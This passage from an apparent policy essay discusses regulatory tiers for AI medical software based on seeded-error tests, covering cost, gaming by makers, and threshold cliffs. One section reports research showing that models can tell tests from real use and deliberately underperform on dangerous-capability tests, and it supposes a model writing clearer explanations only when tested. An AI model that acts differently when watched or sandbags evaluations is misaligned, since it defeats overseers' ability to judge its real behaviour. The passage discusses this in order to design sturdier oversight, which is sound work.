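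The proposal is much less precise about checking. For the second condition, Konrad and colleagues suggest recording whether each output has a check and how evaluators' accuracy changes as the AI becomes more capable than they are. But a score of 0 or 1 can't show whether users catch 44% of errors or 95%. Konrad and colleagues also apply their six conditions to existing laws and rate medicine high on checking, citing the FDA's independent-review test as an example of its strength. They acknowledge that their ratings aren't empirical measurements. The ratings reflect whether a rule or an established practice exists, not how often clinicians catch errors, which a regulator would need to know when using them to set tiers.

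They also accept that some uses have no plausible means of checking. They would not let AI act autonomously in those cases, but would let it support decisions by a named, accountable person. That person could then be blamed for errors nobody could have caught, as Green warned about government algorithms. A seeded-error test would at least show how large this problem is before the person accepts responsibility.

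### The case for severity and autonomy alone

A regulator could set tiers by severity and autonomy, the two axes of the FDA's proposed grid, instead of measuring users. Both are easier to establish before a product goes on sale, and neither depends on how busy its users are. The FDA's 2016 guidance supports using severity. It says the probability of user error is very hard to determine, so severity is a better guide to which hazards a maker must address.

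This is a strong argument for the severity minimum, but not for ruling out measurement. In the earlier example of software that suggests insulin doses, specialists missed 16 of its 40 errors and patients missed 38. Tiers based on severity and autonomy alone would treat use by specialists and use by patients alike, and give the maker no reason to help patients check. Because measurement is difficult, a regulator would do better to give no credit for users' ability to check until the maker produces good evidence of it.

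### Would testing cost too much?

In the antibiotic example, 200 doctors spend three minutes on each of 25 recommendations, or 250 hours in total. At $150 an hour, their time would cost $37,500, plus the cost of preparing the cases. Most companies that sell medical software could afford that, but a company that updates its model every month would struggle to repeat the full test each time. It could run smaller tests for minor updates or rely on continuous planting, as airports do.

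Long outputs would cost far more to test. If each output were a report that took an hour to review, and the test covered one overall conclusion per report, the same design would take 5,000 hours and cost $750,000. Regulators would therefore find it hardest to get evidence about the outputs that users are least able to check.

Under the illustrative rule, the test is optional, and a maker that skips it submits the full number of cases. In the antibiotic example, the reduction is 424 cases. If each case costs $100 to prepare, the maker saves $42,400, slightly more than the cost of the doctors' time. If the doctors had caught far fewer errors, the test would have cost more than it saved. Makers would tend to seek the reduction only when they had reason to expect users to check well, which is roughly what a regulator would want.

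### Can people and models behave differently under test?

People who know they are being watched may check more carefully than usual. The FDA warns that participants in early usability tests can be unrealistically well trained, capable or careful, and the same could happen in a seeded-error test. The tester can reduce this effect by making the review part of a longer task and not telling participants that the test is about errors. Planting errors in ordinary work over several months reduces it further, because people struggle to stay unusually careful for that long. The regulator could also compare the original test with later audits and cancel the system's tier reduction if users catch far fewer errors in practice.

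Models may also behave differently when tested. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. It scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Other researchers have shown that models can deliberately do worse on tests of dangerous abilities. A seeded-error test is less vulnerable to this than most evaluations, because the tester plants the errors and observes the users. But a model that recognised the test could still write clearer explanations than it normally does. Using outputs saved from real work, with patients' details removed, would largely prevent this.

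### Would makers game the measurements?

A maker that designs its own test can choose errors that are easy to spot. An independent laboratory could instead draw the errors from mistakes that the product and its competitors have made, keep them secret and replace them regularly. Konrad and colleagues similarly suggest making the scoring rules public but keeping sensitive tests private.

A worse product can also get a larger reduction. Suppose one program makes 40 mostly obvious errors in 1,000 outputs, and users catch 60% of them. Another makes 10 subtle errors in 1,000 outputs, and users catch 20%. The first leaves 16 uncaught errors and the second leaves 8, yet a rule based only on c × d would give the first the larger reduction. The regulator could prevent this by offering the reduction only to products whose own error rate, measured with the required test cases, is below a set limit.

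If an AI checker helps a maker qualify for a lower risk tier, the lower tier should apply only while that checker is part of the product and switched on.

### Cliffs between categories

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned the FDA about abrupt lines between categories, and the engineering standard ISO 26262 illustrates the problem. Under that standard, a fault that 89% of drivers can control may need a stricter integrity level than one that 90% can control, although no test of a practical size could distinguish the two.

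Cut-off scores in FMEA have a similar weakness. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of severity, occurrence and detection scores and compared Action Priority with an older approach that multiplies the three scores, using a rule that required action whenever the product reached 100. The rule would have missed 249 of the 3,199 combinations that Action Priority rated high, because their products were below 100. It would also have required action on 625 combinations rated low. Barsalou used the cut-off only for the comparison and advises against such thresholds in real analyses.

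Under the illustrative rule, the number of required test cases falls gradually as the checking result, c × d, rises. In tier 3, each percentage point removes eight cases, so a maker gains little by pushing a result from 52% to 53%. The requirement still jumps between severity categories, because a product that could kill starts with twice as many cases as one that could cause serious injury. Makers would therefore have a reason to argue that their product's worst plausible harm is serious injury rather than death. The regulator could publish worked examples to limit such disputes, but it would still have to decide borderline cases by judgement.
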